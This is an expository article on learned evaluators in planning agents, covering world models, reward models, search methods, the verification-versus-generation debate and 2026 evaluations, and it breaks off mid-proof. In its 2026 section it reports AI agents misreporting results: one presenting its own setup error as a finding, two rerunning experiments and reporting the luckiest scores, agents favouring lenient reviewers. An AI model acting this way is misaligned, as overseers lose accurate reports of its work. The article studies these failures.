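# Learned evaluators of world states and plans: how they limit agents, how they are exploited, and how they work with imperfect world models

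## How an agent proposes, predicts and judges

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts the results of several possible courses of action and carries out the one whose predicted result scores best. In the early decades of artificial intelligence, programmers wrote both the prediction rules and the scoring rule by hand. In many current robots and language-model agents, neural networks trained on data do both jobs. This lets agents attempt tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule, such as folding a shirt. Training also introduces mistakes into the scorer, and a planner that searches hard for high scores will tend to find them.

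A robot arm in front of a closed drawer is told to open it. Its generator proposes reaching for the handle and pulling, hooking a finger over the top edge, or pushing the front panel. A world model predicts the state that would follow each motion, for instance that the gripper ends up around the handle or just beside it. An evaluator gives each predicted state a numerical score. Search connects these parts and determines how many motions the generator proposes, which of them the world model simulates further, and which one the motors carry out.

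Even when a world model predicts what will happen, an agent still needs an evaluator to judge whether that outcome makes success more likely. For example, a predicted camera image of a gripper near a handle doesn't show whether the drawer is now more likely to open. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and uses a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from the predicted next observation.

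Language-model agents have the same parts as the arm, but their prediction problem is much easier. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes database queries and short programs as a generator, a discriminator and a planning method. The agent needs hardly any world model to keep track of its own writing, since adding a line to a program yields the longer program with certainty, whereas the arm can't be certain what its actions will do.

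Proposing, predicting and judging are functions, and one network can perform several of them, as Hu, Zhou and colleagues note in *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot agents. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a team at NVIDIA and Stanford fine-tuned a single video-generation model to perform all three. It outputs a robot's next motion, the camera images that would follow, and a value for that future.

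### States, actions and returns

A state $s$ is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the handle, and how far the drawer is open. An action $a$ is one motor command lasting a fraction of a second. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ maps each state to probabilities of actions. The robot has only camera images and joint readings, not the state itself, so a careful treatment makes the policy depend on the whole history of these observations, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) does. Most practical systems treat the latest observation as the state, and the formulas here do the same.

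After each action comes a reward $r$, a number that measures immediate success. For the drawer it might be 1 whenever the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks, called its effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward that arrives after 150 steps keeps about 22% of its weight. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from following a given policy from that state.

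### The score of a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Predicting until the drawer is open may take hundreds of steps, which is slow and increasingly inaccurate. The usual remedy is to predict a few steps and let a value function stand in for everything after them. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, score a plan in this way:

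$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r(\hat s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

The hats mark learned quantities. Prediction starts from the current state, $\hat s_0 = s_0$, and the world model $\hat f$ predicts each later one, $\hat s_{h+1} = \hat f(\hat s_h, a_h)$. (Hansen and colleagues assign the final value to the last state and an action together, which doesn't affect what follows.) In Hansen and colleagues' example, a simulated humanoid has to run. Short-range prediction helps it move its joints accurately, while the final value can guide the direction in which it runs.

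Error enters in three places, and a little algebra separates them. Write $J$ for the score the same plan would get with the true states $s_h$, the true reward $r$ and the true value $V$. If the world is deterministic, then

$$\hat J - J = \underbrace{\sum_{h} \gamma^h \left[\hat r(\hat s_h,a_h) - r(\hat s_h,a_h)\right]}_{\text{rewards}} + \underbrace{\gamma^H \left[\hat V(\hat s_H) - V(\hat s_H)\right]}_{\text{final value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h} \gamma^h \left[r(\hat s_h,a_h) - r(s_h,a_h)\right] + \gamma^H\left[V(\hat s_H) - V(s_H)\right]}_{\text{predicted states}}$$

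In the drawer task, the reward might wrongly give credit when the gripper hovers in front of the handle without touching it. The final value might be too high for a posture in which the wrist cannot pull. If the world model predicts that the fingers will close around the handle when they would slide past it, even a perfect evaluator will give a high score to an outcome that will not happen. An error of the same size on every candidate does not change which plan is chosen, because the planner only compares plans with one another.

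The horizon $H$ determines how much weight each of these terms gets. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 20$, the final value still keeps 82% of its weight. Suppose the arm cannot reach and open the drawer within 20 steps, and only an open drawer earns a reward. Then the true rewards within the horizon are zero for every plan, so the ranking should depend only on $\hat V$. *FlowMPC* (2026) applies an undiscounted version of the same formula to two tasks of this kind, in which a simulated arm picks up objects and earns 1 on success and 0 before. A longer horizon makes the ranking depend less on the value function but more on predictions many steps ahead. Hansen and colleagues start training with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually, because the errors of a half-trained world model would otherwise dominate the plan.

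Most planners of this type execute only the first action of the chosen plan, then observe the world again and make a new plan, a method called model predictive control. This keeps prediction errors from accumulating beyond $H$ steps, because each new plan starts from a real observation.

### Training an evaluator

For many tasks people find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one. A reward model learns from such comparisons. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, whose simulated arm often left its drawer shut when it planned hard against a scorer of this sort, showed a person two short clips side by side and recorded which was better, or "can't tell". The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into the probability of a choice:

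$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Here the score $\hat R(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over the steps of clip $A$. If $A$ scores one point higher than the other clip, the predicted probability that a person chooses $A$ is about 73%; with a two-point lead, it is about 88%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a tie counting as a target of one half. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every clip's score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

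A discriminator learns from individually labelled cases, such as attempts to open a drawer marked as successes or failures. It outputs a probability of success $D(x)$, and training minimises $-\log D(x)$ on the successes and $-\log(1 - D(x))$ on the failures. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a program was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In adversarial imitation, the two labels are "demonstrated by an expert" and "produced by the agent". A success discriminator needs failures to learn from, but collections of demonstrations contain few. When trained only on successful demonstrations, the *Cosmos Policy* model could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of a bag's slider. Planning worked well only after the team added 648 recorded robot attempts that included both successes and failures.

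A value function has to predict a sum of rewards that stretches far into the future. It can do so without waiting for the whole sum. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $\hat V(s)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \hat V(s')$$

so that the function learns partly from its own later predictions, a method called temporal-difference learning. Once the function gives the open drawer its proper value, the state just before it inherits most of that value, then the state before that, back to the arm at rest. Errors travel the same road. If $\hat V$ overrates one posture, the targets for every state that leads there rise as well. Hansen and colleagues compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, a common device for keeping them steady. *Cosmos Policy* avoids this borrowing altogether and trains on the discounted outcome that each recorded attempt actually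 reached, at the cost of having to wait for the attempt to end.

### Optimising against the evaluator

The simplest way to use an evaluator is best-of-N, in which the agent draws N candidates from the generator, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Cosmos Policy* the robot samples several two-second motions. For each motion, the model predicts the future three times and scores each predicted future five times. If most of these scores indicate success, the robot averages only those; otherwise it averages only the scores that indicate failure. It then executes the motion with the best average. On two hard tasks, gathering sweets into a bowl and putting one into a zip bag, this raised the average score by 12.5 points out of 100 over the same robot without planning. Choosing each motion took about five seconds, which is too slow for anything that moves quickly.

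Best-of-N wastes effort on candidates that share an early mistake. Tree search builds plans piece by piece instead, and spends its effort on the promising beginnings. Chen and colleagues use a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Carried over to the drawer, one round of it runs as follows:

1. Select the unfinished plan with the highest score so far, say "move the gripper to the handle".
2. Expand it: the generator proposes next steps, such as closing the fingers or hooking one finger behind the handle.
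3. Simulate: the generator completes each extended plan to the end.
4. Evaluate the completed plans. Each new step receives the highest score among the completions that start from it.
5. Store the extended plans with their scores, and begin again.

The simulation step takes a lot of computation, but Chen and colleagues kept it because the language models in their trials had trouble scoring half-written programs. Other systems train an evaluator specifically on partial work. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these process reward models from outcome reward models, which score only finished answers.

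An arm's actions are continuous numbers, so there is no short list of next steps to branch on, and planners for such robots sample whole action sequences. The method that recurs most often in this literature is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. In the version by Hansen and colleagues, the planner draws many sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, adds some from a learned policy, scores them all with the formula above and keeps the best few. It then recentres the distribution on their weighted average, narrows it, and repeats. Bakshi and Bose use a simpler, single-round form. They add random noise to the motion that a policy copied from demonstrations would make, and give plan $i$ the weight

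$$w_i \propto e^{\hat J_i / \lambda}$$

before averaging. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the search strength. At a very high temperature all plans count equally and the evaluator has no influence. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, all the weight goes to the top-scored plan, and the method becomes best-of-N.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The attempts can take place in the real world or inside the world model, and Gao and colleagues even use predicted values for actions that the policy sampled but never carried out. Wei and colleagues stress that a score affects only one decision in search but has a lasting effect on the policy in reinforcement learning. Errors in the score therefore have lasting effects too. If MPPI comes across an overrated posture, the arm makes one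 bad decision, though it may well repeat the mistake at the next step. A policy trained on the same score learns to go to that posture and will do so with no planner running.

How far any of these methods has moved behaviour away from its starting point is a matter of probability, and the standard measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For an optimised distribution $p$ and a starting distribution $q$,

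$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This measure is the average logarithm of how many times more probable behaviour has become, with the average taken over behaviour drawn from the optimised distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the agent now does things it never did before. For example, if the agent starts with 256 sampled plans weighted equally, putting all the weight on one gives $\log 256 \approx 5.5$, and sharing it equally among the best 16 gives $\log 16 \approx 2.8$.

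The measure can also limit how far training moves a policy. Training on human preferences commonly maximises the expected score minus a penalty $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training. Bakshi and Bose point out that the MPPI weights above are the exact solution of the same problem for a finite set of plans, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A robot's search, which takes a fraction of a second, and a chatbot's training, which takes weeks, can therefore be compared on the same scale.

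### Judging before and after

After the arm moves, the evaluator assesses one real camera image of the drawer. The only source of error at this stage is the evaluator, but it can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues mention a robot system, Thea, that sometimes recorded failed actions as successes and so stored false information about the room for later decisions.

Before the arm moves, the evaluator scores many predicted states at once. Hu and colleagues point out that prediction errors grow with the horizon, and that more candidates give scoring errors more chances to rank a wrong action first. Accuracy on photographs of finished attempts therefore measures a different task from ranking 256 predicted ones.

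The two jobs also differ in timing. Some evaluators compare the video of a whole attempt with a description of the task. Their score can train a policy for the next attempt, but it cannot steer the current one because it depends on frames that do not exist yet. A value function trained on such scores estimates the final score during the attempt, for example when a gripper is halfway to the handle.

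CheckVLA, another system in the survey by Hu and colleagues, falls in between because it checks during the motion. It monitors the robot using predictions of what each action should lead to, and revises the rest of the motion when needed. In simulated household tasks it succeeded 36.1% of the time, against 27.6% for replanning at fixed intervals with the same number of calls to the model. The comparison covers monitoring and revision together, so it does not show how much monitoring alone contributed. The revised plan also had to start from whatever the arm had already done by the time of the check, such as knocking the drawer askew.

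## Is judging or proposing the bottleneck?

When an agent fails to open a drawer, either its generator or its evaluator can be at fault. If the generator never proposed a motion that would have worked, a better evaluator won't help. If it did propose one but the evaluator scored another motion higher, drawing more proposals will help little.

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$. An evaluator accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and the agent keeps drawing answers until the evaluator accepts one. If the evaluator's mistakes on different answers are independent, then

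$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, an accepted answer is right 90% of the time. If the generator is right 20% of the time, that figure falls to 69%, and if it is right 1% of the time, to 8%. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the evaluator will accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

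By contrast, the chance that at least one of $N$ answers is right is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 63% after 100 draws and over 99% after 500. Of those 500 answers, the evaluator accepts, on average, four or five right ones and about fifty wrong ones.

Written as odds, the formula becomes a multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

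This evaluator multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine. When right answers are rare, halving $b$ improves the odds about as much as doubling $p$, while raising $a$ from 90% to 100% improves them by only a ninth. To make accepted answers 90% reliable at $p = 0.01$, an evaluator with $a = 0.9$ would have to accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. Requiring three evaluators of the original quality to all accept an answer would give 88% reliability if their mistakes were independent. Asking the same evaluator three times helps much less, because it will probably accept a wrong answer again if it has accepted it once.

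If $b$ is zero, every accepted answer is right, so drawing more answers directly produces more successes. For most trained evaluators, $b$ is far from zero. Evaluators that give graded scores have a further problem, because when they rank many answers, the ones they overrate most collect at the top.

### Perfect and imperfect selection in 2024

Chen and colleagues measured how much a discriminator's mistakes reduce an agent's performance, using language models available in early 2024. The generator was CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta. It wrote database queries to answer questions from two collections, Spider and the much harder Bird, and short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems from a third, GSM8K.

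They compared three planning methods. Re-ranking is best-of-N with five candidates. In iterative correction, the discriminator picks the best of five candidates and the generator revises it, for up to ten rounds. Tree search, described earlier, builds a program one clause or line at a time.

Chen and colleagues first simulated the discriminator so that they could vary only its quality. The simulation had access to the right answer and used it to compute a true score $s$ between 0 and 1. It returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise, so a discriminator with $\tau = 0.8$ was right at most 80% of the time.

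Re-ranking improved linearly as $\tau$ rose. On the database questions, all three methods needed a discriminator accuracy of around 80% to beat the generator's single most probable answer. Tree search did worse than the other two up to that point, then improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake them. Iterative correction mostly matched re-ranking until the discriminator was perfect.

Tree search depends heavily on the discriminator's accuracy because it uses the discriminator at every step. When a wrong beginning gets a high score, the search explores little else. As a rough guide, if each choice is right 80% of the time, five in a row are all right 33% of the time; at 90%, the figure is 59%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. With CodeLlama-13B judging its own queries on Bird, a question took about 17 seconds with re-ranking, 76 with iterative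 correction and 296 with tree search.

Chen and colleagues tested real discriminators by showing them pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counting how often the correct one scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76.5% on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on the mathematics problems. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo got between 64% and 72%, and CodeLlama-13B between 49% and 62%.

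In half of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, CodeLlama-13B gave the higher score to a query that would not run. So Chen and colleagues ran each program first, gave a score of zero to those that crashed, and showed the discriminator the output of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to about 90% on both sets of database questions. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 72% to 76.5%, probably because a program with a reasoning mistake usually runs without crashing and prints a wrong number.

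The share of questions that the agent finally answered correctly shows where each task went wrong:

| Task | Single most probable answer | Best language-model discriminator, re-ranking five | Perfect discriminator, re-ranking five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 62.3% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Bird (harder queries) | 16.0% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.4% | 47.6% | 64.1% |

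Imperfect judging lowered the score by less than one point on Spider and by about three on Bird. But on Bird, even a perfect discriminator would have failed on 73% of the questions, because none of the five generated queries was right, so the generator was clearly the bottleneck. In mathematics, with the same small generator, choosing perfectly among the answers would have added almost 25 points over taking a single answer. The real discriminator added only eight, so the bottleneck there was judging.

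The 90% threshold has outlasted the models in the experiment, but reaching it does not guarantee that tree search will beat re-ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results reached 90% on Spider's test pairs, yet tree search with it scored 66.0%, against 67.0% for re-ranking. The simulated discriminator made its mistakes at random, whereas a real one repeats them on the same kinds of program. A real one also has to judge new programs that the search keeps producing, which may look nothing like the test pairs.

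On the mathematics problems, when CodeLlama-13B was asked to correct a program, it often copied the program and added explanations in ordinary English. The explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the discriminator's score, but they stopped the program from running. Iterative correction ended at 10.2%, a quarter of what the generator achieved without planning. On Spider, Chen and colleagues looked at 37 questions that re-ranking answered correctly and iterative correction did not. In 15 of them, the correcting agent found the right query, then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

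### Better generators make errors that are harder to find

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that when the generator and evaluator improve together, part of the improvement cancels out, so better models close this gap less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The evaluators wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues measured separately how often the evaluators accepted right answers ($a$ in the formula above) and how often they rejected wrong ones ($1-b$).

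Problem difficulty mainly affected $a$. The evaluators accepted nearly all correct answers on easy problems but rejected many on hard ones. After reading individual cases, Zhou and colleagues suggest this happens because the evaluator tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the evaluators caught wrong answers.

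How often an evaluator catches a wrong answer depends on which model produced it. In mathematics, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the formula, $b$ rises from 0.32 to 0.83. If both generators were right half the time and the evaluator accepted 95% of right answers from each, an accepted answer would be right 75% of the time with the weaker generator and 53% with the stronger one, barely above the 50% expected without an evaluator. Weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect. A strong model that overlooks a case at the start will often reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

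An evaluator is therefore most useful to a mediocre generator. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by at most about ten points at any level of difficulty. For strong generators like this one, and for very hard or very easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o and with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

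Skill at solving problems helped evaluators most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of $a$ and $1-b$ levelled off around 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The models are now more than a year old. Longer reasoning improved checking where Zhou and colleagues tried it, but errors from stronger generators were still harder to catch. All the problems had known answers, so the study leaves out questions without them, where a good evaluator would be most useful.

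In their 2026 survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% over a single attempt where a program can reliably check the final answer, mainly in mathematics and programming. Their guide for practitioners rates code execution as a reliable signal. For questions that draw on retrieved documents, where an agent can check only part of the answer, they warn that tree search is fragile when scores are noisy.

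### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people think a weak evaluator can supervise a strong generator because checking work is easier than doing it. The conjecture that P ≠ NP seems to support them. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, which implies that solving some of these problems takes far longer than checking their solutions.

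The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this proves much less than people think. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy. His counterexample, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), is that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

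Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Everyday delegation works like this. People review papers with less effort than it takes to write them, and they can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it.

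For an evaluator, Christiano's advice means rejecting any answer it cannot follow. This lowers both $b$ and $a$, but the gain in reliability can be well worth the loss of some right answers. With $p = 0.2$, accepted answers are 88% reliable if the evaluator accepts 30% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, compared with 69% if it accepts 90% and 10%. The stricter evaluator needs about 15 draws for each accepted answer instead of four.

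Wentworth answered that evaluation becomes hard when something is working against the evaluator. Reviewing is easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake. Writing secure software is easier than confirming that a given piece of software is secure, because the confirmation has to cover every possible attack. Asking for clearer work doesn't help if the generator is getting better at producing work that merely looks clear. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive, because optimisation against the evaluator's score has the same effect.

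Christiano conceded that finding a security flaw can be extremely hard, but pointed out that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has shown where it is. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and people could check the flaws it reports. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise even after someone explains them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Another commenter objected that the scheme only confirms that a particular problem exists, while the user wants to know that none are left.

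Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the generator has to provide. One commenter gives the example of a semiprime, a product of two prime numbers. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but someone given only the product has to factor it, which no ordinary computer can do for a number with many hundreds of digits. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Similarly, it is easy to check that a program stops if it comes with a proof that it does.

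A plan to reorganise a company or cross a crowded room rarely comes with comparable evidence, because most of the evidence lies in the future. The claim that no step will go badly wrong covers everything that might happen, much like the claim that software has no security holes. Engineers often avoid such checks by restricting what the generator can produce. Another commenter mentions that many websites let users write in a simple formatting language because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary web code is harmless.

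AI researcher Jason Wei predicted in 2025 that the easier a task's result is to verify, the easier it will be to train AI to do the task. Zhou and colleagues credit him with the phrase "verification asymmetry" for tasks that are much easier to check than to do.

The argument is that if a program can check thousands of attempts without error and with little compute, each round of reinforcement learning raises $p$. Reliable judging during training therefore improves the model's later proposals, and the finished model may not need the checker at all. Wei's view implies that AI would improve very unevenly, with the fastest progress on tasks where someone can build a good automatic checker.

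### The missing assessor

Harth (2025), in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, explains unevenness differently. He divides human thinking into a thought generator, which produces ideas unconsciously, and a thought assessor, which deliberately weighs them. He says language models have only the generator, so they resemble a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind. Harth draws part of his argument from Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, and cites Byrnes's essays on valence, the brain's sense of whether a thought is good or bad, to support the division.

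Harth thought that models could assess things only by using a generator to imitate an assessor, writing down a step, reading it and producing the next one. He tried them on a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle, in which four adjacent cards must each sit between two equal numbers and the other three must not. (One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.) The April 2023 version of GPT-4 guessed and was wrong. A June 2023 version wrote out a chain of reasoning, usually with a mistake in it. Models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, checked their conclusions and went back when a check failed.

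Harth then divided such reasoning into three nested types. Type A is any reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Type B is the part of A where it is hard to check whether a step is correct. Type C is the part of B that involves inventing a new concept to make a problem easier to think about. In February 2025, he thought models could do a little of A, were worse at B, and were worse still at C. He estimated that they could manage about four consecutive steps, but admitted he had made the number up. He thought general intelligence would have to outdo what a clever person can work out in ten years, so he expected it to take more than ten years to arrive, perhaps fifteen.

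Harth also said it would prove him wrong if long reasoning turned out to be a single trick and models went from four steps to a thousand within two years.

There were reasons to doubt the argument even then. It doesn't show that an assessor has to be a separate module. The *Cosmos Policy* robot, for example, proposes and evaluates with a single network. Companies will also spend heavily on assessment once they know it is the bottleneck. Harth would have to reply that assessment is harder to learn than generation. He believes this because he thinks the brain uses fundamentally different processes for the two, but he acknowledged that the post does not establish it.

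Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, located the problem outside the model, in the difficulty of measuring real-world success. Suppose AI systems take over AI research completely and work in a data centre cut off from the rest of the economy. They could keep producing new training methods, but they would have only proxy tests to judge whether a method had made the next model better at running a company or designing drones. The models would improve at the tests, but not necessarily at the tasks the tests stand in for.

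Reed's example comes from software, where the tests are unusually good. Even so, almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, would not have satisfied the programs' maintainers. Most jobs have no comparable test. For example, the internet has plenty of advice on negotiating but very few complete records of negotiations, so a model trained on it learns to produce advice that reads well.

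Reed doubts that simulating customers, opponents and voters can work, because some of the information does not exist until real people make choices. He compares this to preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He plans for weeks, and his plans fail within minutes of starting to play with other people.

Much of this argument concerns practice as well as judgement, so it applies to generators too. It also depends heavily on the isolation. A company that sells its models learns every day where they fail, and Reed himself concludes that deployment will supply the missing signal. He gives a reason to expect slower progress outside software and mathematics, though he calls his own claims bombastic. Still, he and Jason Wei agree on the main point, that the supply of trustworthy evaluation determines where AI improves.

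### What happened in 2026

Mathematics came close to a natural experiment. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and many of the proofs were checked in Lean, a programming language in which a small program confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, after it had helped solve long-open problems.

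Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. If an evaluator accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, fewer than one in a hundred accepted proofs will be correct, and mathematicians will have to read them all. Lean reduces $b$, the rate at which wrong proofs are accepted, practically to zero. After three thousand attempts, the model has a 95% chance of having found a correct proof, and Lean identifies which one it is. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

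This made much of Harth's forecast outdated. He expected models to lengthen their chains of reasoning gradually, but within two years they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Where a machine can check the result, models reached a thousand steps of reasoning about as soon as he had conceded they might. Jason Wei's rule fits these events much better.

The proofs are also evidence against the idea that models can do nothing of type B. Lean confirms each inference, but it doesn't indicate which lemma to try first or whether a promising line is a dead end. Choosing well among such options takes the kind of judgement Harth thought models lacked. However, models may need less of it when they can make thousands of failed attempts, and a finished proof alone doesn't show whether it came from good judgement or many attempts.

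Results were different on tasks without a checker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on work from its own office and graded the output by hand against the standard it sets for its staff. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that no model met that standard on any task. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

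The failures Hong describes are mostly failures of judgement. In research tasks, the models stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would make best-of-N selection unreliable whenever the candidates included a human answer, and adding more candidates would not fix it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round of the same project. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few words to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round, and on average their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and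 data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

Even so, poor judgement doesn't explain every failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results, although their working notes show that they had judged correctly that this would inflate the scores.

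The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so they did not have to come up with the idea, but they still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Judgement also matters here, because a researcher with better judgement might have suspected that the implementation was at fault before abandoning a method that works.

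*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) gave two agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's original researchers to grade the results. The agents reviewed their own drafts and found many of the faults that the experts later found, but they responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

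Their self-criticism was also too mild. R&D World (2026), reporting on the same work, says that one agent's reviews never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, but mostly returned "weak reject" where the experts rejected the paper outright. When several automated reviewers disagreed, the agents gave most weight to the most lenient. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. An evaluator that finds the right faults is of little use if the agent doesn't respond by looking for something better, and failure to do so was the most conspicuous problem in these runs.

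*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), a larger test released in December, gave 13 models 45 AI research tasks, including designing architectures and building better evaluators. Each task has a baseline and a best possible score, and hidden tests measure how much of the gap between them an agent closes. GPT-6.2 Astra led with an average of 29.7%, and no model averaged above 6.2% on tasks about the first and largest stage of training. The best possible score is often unreachable, such as 100% accuracy, so 29.7% doesn't show how the models compare with human researchers. But the agents still had much room to improve even though a program scores these tasks. An objective measure of the final result is evidently not enough when each experiment takes a lot of resources and the agent has to choose a few to run.

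Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch had to grade its office tasks by hand, which is slow, and Harth's remaining claim depends on the tasks that are hard to grade automatically.

The claim is that models are bad at reasoning nobody can easily check and will stay bad at it without something new in their design. The tests from the autumn of 2026 support the first half. They are very weak evidence for the second, because a shortage of training signal, as Jason Wei and Reed describe it, would produce the same pattern in a model with no missing part. Training a model on a large supply of expert judgements of unfinished research could separate the two explanations. If the model then chose well among research directions in a field where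 it had seen no such judgements, Harth's explanation would be hard to defend.

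## Why picking the highest score misleads

An evaluator whose errors average zero can still mislead a planner. Suppose it scores 256 plans for opening a drawer, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. A plan is more likely to score highest if its error is positive, so the chosen plans turn out worse, on average, than their scores predict.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its score, and suppose that each score equals the true value on average. Write $w$ for the option with the highest score and $k$ for the option that is really best. Then

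$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_k \;\ge\; \hat v_k - v_k$$

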